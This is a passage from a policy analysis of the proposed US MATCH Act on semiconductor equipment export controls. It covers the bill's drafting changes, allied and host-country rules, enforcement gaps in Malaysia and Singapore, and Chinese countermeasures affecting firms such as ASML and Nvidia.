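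The bill also covers foreign products made with American technology and machines containing chips that were "presumptively" designed or produced with it. A toolmaker would therefore find it very hard to show that a modern machine was outside the bill. But the December 2024 rule already has a zero threshold for some tools. The bigger change would be for the Netherlands and Japan, which would lose the benefit of their exemption unless they adopted matching controls.

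The definition of servicing is just as broad. It covers work done in person or remotely, including installation, calibration, repair, software updates, troubleshooting, training, process adjustments and "transfer of industry best practices for maintenance". The last three are know-how, but the control would depend on the machine, not on where the knowledge came from. If a Japanese engineer taught SMIC's staff to get better results from a covered etching machine, the lesson would need a licence, even if everything in it came from the engineer's own experience.

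Read literally, the licence requirement would apply to anyone who serviced a covered machine, including the fab's own technicians, but BIS could not enforce that inside China. In practice, it would have power over ASML, Tokyo Electron and other companies that need American parts. A ban would affect lithography far more than etching.

### Existing foreign-owned fabs

The bill exempts fabs in China that exist when it becomes law, as long as a company based outside China still owns and operates them. The plants in Xi'an, Wuxi, Dalian and Nanjing should all qualify. The exemption would end if the owner sold to a Chinese buyer. A plant would be worth less to that buyer because the buyer couldn't get new tools or servicing for it from abroad.

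The exemption does not limit an existing fab's size or technology. Tools for the empty space in Dalian could qualify because the building already exists. BIS's annual licences would remain the main restriction on such upgrades.

### Could the partner clause catch an allied firm?

The introduced bill contained a clause on business partners that went much further than the rest. It would have banned sales and servicing to advanced Chinese fabs and to any "covered facility" connected with SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong or any Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment. The clause then added any entity that has a joint venture, a joint development or research agreement, a technology transfer or collaboration agreement, or a similar arrangement with one of these companies.

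The definition covers advanced fabs in general only if they are in China or another country of concern, but the part about named companies and their partners applies regardless of location. ST's agreement with Hua Hong is a good test case for this difference.

The bill names Hua Hong, and ST's transfer of its 40-nanometre process to that company looks like a technology transfer agreement. ST would therefore be a covered partner, and any facility it owned anywhere, including its plant in Crolles, France, would be a covered facility. If the Netherlands had not adopted matching controls by the deadline, the bill would have required the United States to prohibit Dutch exports of covered tools to Crolles. It would also have required a policy of denying licences to service the machines already there.

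Read literally, then, the clause could cover allied firms outside China, including ST and possibly TSMC. The definition also includes a facility that "is or ever has been" manufacturing at the direction of one of the named companies, and TSMC made Huawei's chips in Taiwan until 2020. If a contract chipmaker works at its customer's direction, the fabs that made those chips would be covered permanently, even though TSMC stopped the work when the US government told it to.

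Samsung's position would have been less clear, since a patent licence from YMTC need not transfer any technology and so might not count as a "similar type of arrangement". If it did count, the exemption for existing foreign-owned fabs would not have fully protected Samsung's Xi'an fab, because that exemption applies only to the part of the covered facility definition about advanced fabs in general.

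It is doubtful that officials would have applied the clause this way. Congress was plainly concerned with China, and shutting down French and Taiwanese fabs that American companies rely on would make no sense. The clause also refers to companies described in "paragraph (10)(B)", which does not exist and is apparently a drafting error for paragraph (8)(B). A court would probably correct the number, but the mistake suggests that nobody had checked the clause closely.

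The rest of the bill leaves the question open. One provision requires full American restrictions on covered facilities "in countries of concern", which suggests that Congress meant only those countries. But a court might equally conclude that Congress knew how to limit a provision to China and chose not to elsewhere. ST's lawyers could not have ignored that risk. Even without enforcement, the clause would have discouraged allied companies from signing or renewing agreements with Hua Hong.

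### What the committee changed

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to the legislative tracker *S.4281 · H.R.8170 · 119th Congress*. The new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), dropped the partner clause and no longer named Huawei or Hua Hong. The bill would therefore no longer cover ST's plant in Crolles, and it would cover Hua Hong's 40-nanometre line in Wuxi only if the same facility also made advanced chips.

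In June, Baumgartner offered a version as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The amendment kept most of the committee's changes and gave officials more discretion.

| Provision | Introduced, 2 April | Committee text, April | Defence bill amendment, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
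| Licence policy for tools | Denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at covered facilities | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required | Licence required |
| American content threshold | Zero | Zero | Zero |
| Partners of named Chinese firms | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Tools that officials must include | All immersion DUV machines, several etching and deposition types, and all tools already controlled across China | Tools and parts that the United States or an ally already controls strictly, plus specified US control categories | Specified US control categories only |
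| Test for adding other tools | China cannot match the world market leader when the act becomes law | China cannot match the world market leader | China cannot match American and allied products |

A presumption of denial allows exceptions, unlike a policy of denial. The change on servicing is harder to interpret because the committee text requires a licence without stating in the same provision how officials should judge applications. Elsewhere, the text requires officials to certify that they review servicing "under the same standard" as exports, which implies a presumption of denial.

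Both later versions suggest using an existing rule, General Prohibition 10, to control servicing. That rule forbids companies to service an item they know was exported illegally. It could stop repairs to smuggled machines, but most of the DUV machines in China arrived lawfully. To restrict servicing of those, BIS would need to create a new licence requirement.

The bill as introduced would have listed tools based on what China could make on the day it became law, so a tool that China could not make then would have stayed on the list even if Naura later mastered it. Later versions drop the fixed date and require a review each year. Officials could add tools that turn out to be bottlenecks and remove those that Chinese companies have learned to make well, except in categories that the law itself requires. This approach fits the evidence that restrictions work better in lithography than in cleaning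 or etching.

Under another provision, a "rule of construction", the act does not direct officials to impose unilateral controls that allied countries do not match in practice. American toolmakers have good reason to want this provision, because they have already lost sales to Tokyo Electron. But a reluctant administration that cannot make Dutch or Japanese controls equivalent could also argue that the act does not oblige it to tighten US controls.

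The June version also lets officials keep their certifications to Congress confidential, so the public might not learn that an ally had met the deadline or why the government had granted an extension.

### What the later versions would still reach

The provision on Chinese toolmakers may be the most important one to survive. All three versions cover every facility of any chipmaking equipment company that is based in China or has a Chinese ultimate parent. If Japan did not block sales of covered components to Naura and AMEC, the United States would have to do so, using its jurisdiction over American content and technology. This would close the gap that lets a Japanese supplier replace an American one. Under the House committee text, officials would have to consider lasers, optics, power generators and electrostatic chucks in particular, although Naura already makes some replacement chucks.

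This provision has no geographical limit either. Mattson's ultimate parent is in Beijing, so its factories in the United States and Germany could count as covered facilities. A Chinese toolmaker could not avoid the restrictions by building its machines in Singapore or Malaysia. It is less clear whether a Chinese parts maker, such as Shenyang Fortune, would count as a producer of "semiconductor manufacturing equipment". If it did, its plant in Singapore could lose access to American and allied machines and materials even if it never sold to a Chinese fab.

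Without the partner clause, the bill has little effect on technology licences, joint development or manufacturing contracts. ST could keep sending orders to Hua Hong, and a European company could license a process to a Chinese fab as long as no covered items or servicing were involved. The introduced text addressed those ties by exposing the foreign partner's own factories to restrictions. A narrower clause could have applied only to the Chinese facility that received the technology, which would have exempted Crolles while still restricting tools for the line in Wuxi.

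### Where the bill stands

The House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had already blocked their chamber's version for the same reason.

A July news report posted by the Office of Senator Banks (2026) described significant opposition in the technology industry to the MATCH Act and two related bills on AI chips. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed all three, while three conservative groups urged House leaders to keep them in the final defence bill.

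On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three bills needed to join the defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The text released on 8 December, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), included the MATCH Act.

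McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that this version was softer than the original but would still require a ban on using American technology in exports of several critical advanced tools that China can now buy. By his description, the act keeps its main purpose of using American technology to control allied sales but covers a narrower range of tools than the April bill. The same defence bill would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips to China for 18 months and require businesses to track their chips.

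On 9 December 2026 the MATCH Act was still not law. The House was expected to vote within days on the defence bill that included it, and the Dutch government was lobbying against the act, according to The Hague Insider's *Inside the Dutch lobby against the MATCH Act* (2026). The bill also needed the Senate's approval and President Trump's signature. Congress had passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act had a much better chance of becoming law than it would have had alone.

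## Rules in allied countries, host countries and China

Under the MATCH Act, American officials would have to judge whether each ally controls chipmaking tools as strictly as the United States does. This is difficult because the allies regulate different things. The Dutch and Japanese governments mostly control machines, while South Korea and Taiwan are more concerned with keeping their own companies' technology from leaving. Taiwan also reviews those companies' investments in China.

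### Four acts in four countries

The table covers national rules only. A company may also need an American licence for the same transaction.

| Act | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exporting a chipmaking tool | Licence for EUV, immersion DUV and some deposition and inspection tools | Licence for 23 types of tool | Licence mainly for tools on internationally agreed lists | Licence for listed tools, and for shipments to Huawei or SMIC |
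| Servicing a tool in China | Licence for controlled parts, software and technical information | Licence for controlled parts, software and technical information | Licence for controlled parts, software and technical information | Licence for controlled items, and approval if the work counts as technical cooperation |
| Licensing technology to a Chinese firm | Licence if the technology is on a control list | Licence for listed technology, and advance notice for some other production methods | Approval or notice for national core technologies | Approval |
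| Investing in a Chinese chip plant | No approval needed | No approval needed | No separate approval, but technology sent to the plant may need it | Approval, with a limit on how advanced the plant may be |

The Dutch licence requirement began in September 2023 with ASML's newer immersion DUV machines and some deposition tools. A year later the government added two older immersion models, including the NXT:1980i, which Chinese fabs had been buying in large numbers. Officials judge each application, so ASML can still sell some of these machines to China. Japan's list of 23 tools dates from July 2023. It does not name China, but China is not among the 40 or so friendly destinations for which exporters have simpler procedures.

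Neither country has a general ban on working at advanced Chinese fabs, as the United States does. A Dutch engineer may need a licence to bring a controlled part or software update to SMIC, but generally not to recalibrate a machine that is already there.

Japan has gone a little further on know-how. Since the end of 2024, companies have had to notify the economy ministry before they transfer manufacturing methods abroad for certain products in which Japan is strong, such as photoresist. The ministry can then discuss the risks with the company and, if necessary, require a licence. The notifications could give officials early warning of a joint venture, although the list of products is short.

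### South Korea's core technologies

South Korea keeps a list of several dozen "national core technologies", in fields from shipbuilding to batteries, and memory chips feature prominently on it. If the state helped pay for the research, a company needs the industry ministry's approval to send the technology abroad. If the company paid for all the research itself, it has to notify the ministry, which can stop the transfer on national security grounds. A 2022 law created a shorter list of strategic technologies that need approval regardless of who paid for the research. These include NAND processes with 128 or more layers and DRAM processes at 16 nanometres or below.

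The rules also cover transfers to a company's own foreign subsidiaries. Samsung should therefore need the Korean government's approval to use its 286-layer process in Xi'an, as well as American licences for the tools. The government has less control over SK Hynix's plant in Dalian, because the process there came from Intel.

The ministry also uses approvals to help Korean industry. In 2017 it let LG Display build an OLED screen plant in Guangzhou, China, on conditions that included using more Korean equipment and materials and making its next investment in South Korea. Conditions like these keep orders away from Chinese suppliers. But a ministry whose main concern is keeping Korean companies ahead may approve a transfer that strengthens a Chinese plant, as long as those companies have better technology at home.

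The 2022 law also lets companies sign contracts with key specialists that restrict moves to foreign competitors. Such a contract could stop a Korean engineer from joining CXMT, but the provision would do little to stop Chinese engineers whom Samsung trained in Xi'an from doing so.

### Taiwan's limits on its own companies

Taiwanese companies need government approval to invest in mainland China or to enter into technical cooperation with a mainland firm. Technical cooperation includes licensing know-how and patents, so Taiwan can review a patent licence that American export law does not cover.

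Taiwanese officials have applied an "N minus 1" rule to chip plants, which requires a plant in China to be at least one process generation behind the company's best in Taiwan. TSMC's Nanjing plant opened in 2018 with a 16-nanometre process, when TSMC was already making finer chips at home. A 2025 amendment to the Industrial Innovation Act strengthened the government's control over large investments abroad, and officials later spoke of keeping TSMC's foreign plants two generations behind.

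This protects Taiwan's lead, but an older Taiwanese process can still give a Chinese company technology it lacks. Powerchip's 90-nanometre process was several generations behind TSMC's best in 2015, yet it helped Nexchip get started. Approval also depends on what the applicant tells officials. Taiwan's investment commission approved UMC's agreement with Fujian Jinhua in 2016, before UMC's team used files stolen from Micron to carry it out.

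In 2022, Taiwan amended its National Security Act so that a person who steals a "national core key technology" for China can go to prison for up to 12 years. These technologies include chip processes at 14 nanometres and below. In June 2025, Taiwan also put Huawei and SMIC on its own list of restricted buyers.

### The Dutch objections

The Dutch government objects to the MATCH Act mainly on legal grounds. It believes each country should set its own export rules, and a foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" in November 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. Foreign trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and could leave ASML unable to do any business in China, as Quell (2026) reported in *Trade minister hits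 out at US bill to curb ASML sales*.

Sjoerdsma also said that if the act passed, the government would ask Washington not to enforce it (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). That request might succeed, because the White House opposed the bill in the summer and the rule of construction in the House committee's text could give it a reason not to enforce the act.

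The Dutch parliament then warned Congress in a letter that the United States risked undermining the technological advantage it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

ASML could lose a lot of money, though published estimates are hard to reconcile. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports a warning from its finance chief, Roger Dassen, that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent and operating income by 16 to 17 percent. This seems high for servicing alone, since ASML expects all its business in China, including new machines, to provide about 20 percent of its 2026 sales, so the estimate may include lost machine sales. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the potential loss at up to $9 billion in sales, which would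 be most of ASML's current business in China.

The Dutch security argument against a ban is that it would make Chinese companies develop their own machines sooner. The Dutch government would rather judge licences case by case. Critics in Europe also find it inconsistent that Washington wants to stop ASML's sales while letting Nvidia sell some advanced AI chips to China. But a DUV machine can produce chips for many years, while an Nvidia chip only gives its buyer computing power.

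CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* argues that cutting off CXMT and YMTC, two Chinese memory makers that rely heavily on ASML's machines, would have commercial effects well beyond ASML because it would worsen the memory shortage for everyone. Memory prices rose by about 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026 as AI data centres bought up supply. The argument is probably right, but it also means that ASML's tools and engineers are helping Chinese memory makers expand, which the bill's supporters want to stop.

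### The American case that voluntary alignment leaves gaps

When the bill's sponsors introduced it in April, they argued in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* that differences between national rules let Chinese fabs buy from allied firms the tools and servicing that American firms may not provide. Republican senator Pete Ricketts said this puts American companies last. McGuire, who supports the bill, said that chipmaking equipment is the largest Dutch export to China and the second-largest Japanese one.

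The growth of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted Chinese companies after 2022 supports the claim about gaps. IO+ reports that CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. Such a stockpile would weaken a ban on new sales and make servicing more important. IO+ estimates that yields would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance.

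It is less clear that negotiation has failed. CSIS reports that BIS has restricted travel to meetings of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the 42-country group that agrees on common lists of sensitive goods, and has cut back its staff's contact with foreign governments. Many of the experts who negotiated earlier agreements have left. Some of the remaining gaps may exist because Washington has stopped working on them. The MATCH Act would also rely on BIS to judge and persuade the allies.

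The two sides also disagree about what counts as foreign interference. Washington claims jurisdiction over foreign machines because they contain American technology, such as Cymer's light sources. An American official could say that ASML is free to sell what it likes if it stops using that technology. The Dutch could answer that ASML built its business on those parts when no such condition applied, and that no other company could supply enough light sources. The bill's supporters believe allies have a choice because they can avoid the American controls by adopting their own, but the Dutch believe they are being threatened into choosing.

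Dutch and Japanese rules suggest that both countries can control items that the Wassenaar group has not listed, although CSIS says they cannot. The Dutch government restricted immersion DUV machines in 2023 under a provision of European Union law that lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security. Dutch and Japanese officials could choose to go further. CSIS is more convincing when it says that broad new controls would take a lot of legislative work, and that tariffs and American threats against a NATO ally have made cooperating with the United States on controls unpopular in both countries.

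If the MATCH Act passes, the Dutch government plans to work with the rest of the European Union to limit its effects, possibly with countermeasures, according to a Reuters report. The report is cited in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The EU has a "blocking statute" that forbids European companies from complying with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. The European Commission could propose adding the MATCH Act to it, but there is no public sign that it has decided to.

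### What Malaysia and Singapore check

Malaysia and Singapore host the relocated suppliers but do not make leading chip tools, and their laws give them little reason to object to those suppliers. Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act and Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act require permits to export listed goods or technology, or to send them through the country. Both countries' lists largely follow international agreements and often do not cover a precision metal part for an etching machine, regardless of who owns the factory that makes it.

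Both governments have reasonable records of who owns a factory. Companies have to report their main owners to each country's business registry, and in Malaysia a manufacturer with at least 75 full-time staff needs a licence from the investment ministry. KFM's plant in Penang, with about 260 employees, is well above that size. But these systems exist to fight money laundering and guide industrial policy, so officials would not normally ask whether the parent company in Suzhou also sells to Naura, and they would have no legal ground to refuse the plant if it did.

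Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls as such, but it can prosecute deception. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled server suppliers about where the servers would end up. The servers may have contained Nvidia chips. An honest Chinese parts maker that discloses its ownership does not commit this offence.

Both countries have a lot to lose from a stricter approach. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said in December 2026 that the latest American chip restrictions could affect tens of thousands of Malaysian workers. He also stressed the importance of trade with the United States, citing exports worth 100 billion ringgit (about 31 billion Singapore dollars). He had raised the matter with Singapore's prime minister and hoped Southeast Asian countries would take a common position, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian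 PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026). Anwar also described both President Trump and President Xi as friends. A government in that position is unlikely to expel Chinese suppliers to please Washington, but it is also unlikely to protect them if that would mean losing access to American technology.

### Malaysia's missing list of chip buyers

Enforcement difficulties became public in Malaysia in late 2026. In November the United States announced that shipments of advanced chips to four Southeast Asian countries would need its permission, as Hindustan Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* (2026) reports. Malaysian officials began reviewing past shipments for illegal re-exports and prepared to notify 117 approved data centre projects of the American requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on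 AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that the authorities lacked proper records of who was buying advanced Nvidia processors. He asked the United States for the names of companies importing them (The News International, 2026, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*).

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required anyone exporting American AI chips from the country, or moving them through it, to notify the government 30 days in advance. But the rule applies when chips leave, and smugglers have no reason to report their shipments. To notice that chips have gone missing, officials would need to know who originally received them. Nvidia and the server makers have much of that information, and the new American licences should produce more of it.

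Uncertainty about the chips has already held up financing for planned Malaysian data centres. Bankers said that about half of all such deals had stalled (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

Chip resale is a different problem from supplier relocation. A company that secretly sends Nvidia processors from Malaysia to China is diverting a controlled product, and a good list of importers would help catch it. But a Chinese parts maker in Penang operates openly, and the list would not show what the supplier learns from Applied Materials or passes on to its parent company.

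The chip case is still useful evidence about enforcement. AI processors are expensive, come from a handful of companies and attract intense American attention, yet Malaysia could not identify who had bought them. It would find it much harder to trace ceramic parts and valves through several layers of subcontractors, or to monitor video calls between engineers in Penang and Suzhou. To limit relocated suppliers, Washington will probably have to work through the toolmakers that give them orders and drawings.

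### Chinese merger conditions

China's market regulator can review a merger between two foreign companies if both have large enough sales in China. It can block the deal, delay it or attach conditions. In August 2023 Intel abandoned its $5.4 billion purchase of the Israeli chipmaker Tower after failing to get Chinese approval in time, and paid Tower a termination fee of $353 million.

The conditions China's regulator attaches to merger approvals can directly benefit Chinese chip companies. In December 2021, it approved SK Hynix's purchase of Intel's NAND business, including the Dalian plant. The regulator required SK Hynix to keep expanding its output of certain data-centre drives for five years, supply Chinese customers on fair terms and help another company enter the market for those drives. The published decision did not name that company, so outsiders cannot tell whether a Chinese firm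 benefited or by how much.

Unlike the local-partner requirements that foreign firms faced in joint ventures, a condition like this doesn't require the foreign company to share ownership of its plant, and it comes from a competition authority with a recognised legal role. It can still strengthen a local competitor with the market leader's help, as those requirements could.

### China's limits on taking technology out

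Beijing also restricts what Chinese companies may take abroad. Its catalogue of controlled technologies bans the export of some rare-earth processing methods, and the rules cover transfers through foreign investment as well as sales. Many precision motors need powerful magnets made with rare earths, so a Chinese company could make motors for chipmaking tools in Malaysia but might have to keep buying the magnet materials from China. Sheet-metal work such as KFM's does not involve comparably secret technology.

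These limits keep some valuable work in China when a supplier relocates. They also make the new plant depend on Chinese inputs, which defeats part of the customer's purpose in asking for the move.

In October 2025 China went further and announced a rule similar to the American rules on foreign-made goods. A product made anywhere would have needed a Chinese licence if certain Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 percent or more of its value, far below the usual American threshold. Officials would have reviewed licence applications case by case for uses in advanced chips and the tools to make them. China suspended the rule a month later under the trade truce that also led BIS to suspend its affiliates rule.

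### Penalties for leaving

China can punish foreign companies that cut ties with Chinese ones. Its "unreliable entity list", created in 2020, covers foreign firms that violate market principles by breaking off normal dealings with a Chinese company, or that discriminate against one. Listed firms can lose the right to trade with China or invest there. In February 2025 the commerce ministry listed PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, after accusing it of boycotting cotton from the Xinjiang region.

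An American toolmaker that drops its Chinese suppliers runs a similar risk. Chinese officials could treat Veeco's written directive as discrimination, while verbal instructions like those reported at Lam and Applied leave less evidence. A company that moves an order to Malaysia and can show that the new supplier is cheaper will be much harder to accuse of discrimination.

In April 2026 China issued its Regulations on Industrial Chain and Supply Chain Security, which took effect immediately. CSIS describes them as combining tools from different laws, such as export controls and measures against foreign sanctions, into one framework. The regulations give officials a firmer basis for acting against a company whose move they consider hostile. Their effect on companies will depend largely on how officials distinguish such a move from one made to cut costs or be nearer customers.

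The Chinese government has not said how it would respond if the MATCH Act became law. In July 2026, its embassy in Washington warned against "arbitrary disruption" of supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*) but announced no specific countermeasure.

### Companies under conflicting orders

These rules can conflict, leaving a company unable to obey them all. Nvidia is the clearest example so far. When it bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020, the Chinese regulator made it promise to keep supplying processors to China on fair terms. In 2022 the United States banned sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. In September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's competition law and the conditions of the merger. The regulator gave no details, but Nvidia could not have sold those chips to China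 without breaking American law.

SK Hynix has faced a milder version of this conflict in Dalian. The Chinese merger condition called for growing output of data-centre drives, while BIS refused to license tools for expansion. The company could meet both demands, at some cost, by using memory chips from its Korean plants in the drives or by getting more memory from each wafer in Dalian.

ASML would have fewer ways to avoid a conflict between American and Chinese law. If the MATCH Act were in force without matching Dutch controls, and SMIC asked ASML to repair an immersion machine, Dutch law would allow the repair but American law would forbid it without a licence. ASML might also have a contract to do the repair. China's Blocking Rules of 2021 let the commerce ministry order companies in China, including ASML's Chinese subsidiaries, not to comply with foreign laws that unjustifiably restrict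 their business with third countries. If the ministry issued such an order, SMIC could sue a subsidiary that refused the repair.

ASML would almost certainly obey the United States. It could survive the loss of its Chinese sales, but without Cymer's light sources it could hardly build lithography machines for anyone. China might fine ASML, award damages against it or restrict materials that its suppliers need. These penalties could raise ASML's costs without changing its decision.

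If the Netherlands adopted matching controls, ASML's legal position would be easier, because the company would be following its home country's law and the Blocking Rules would be harder to invoke. But China might then retaliate against the Netherlands. In the autumn of 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in Nijmegen. CSIS attributes the decision partly to American pressure over the affiliates rule. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and the resulting shortage stopped production at Honda factories in Mexico.
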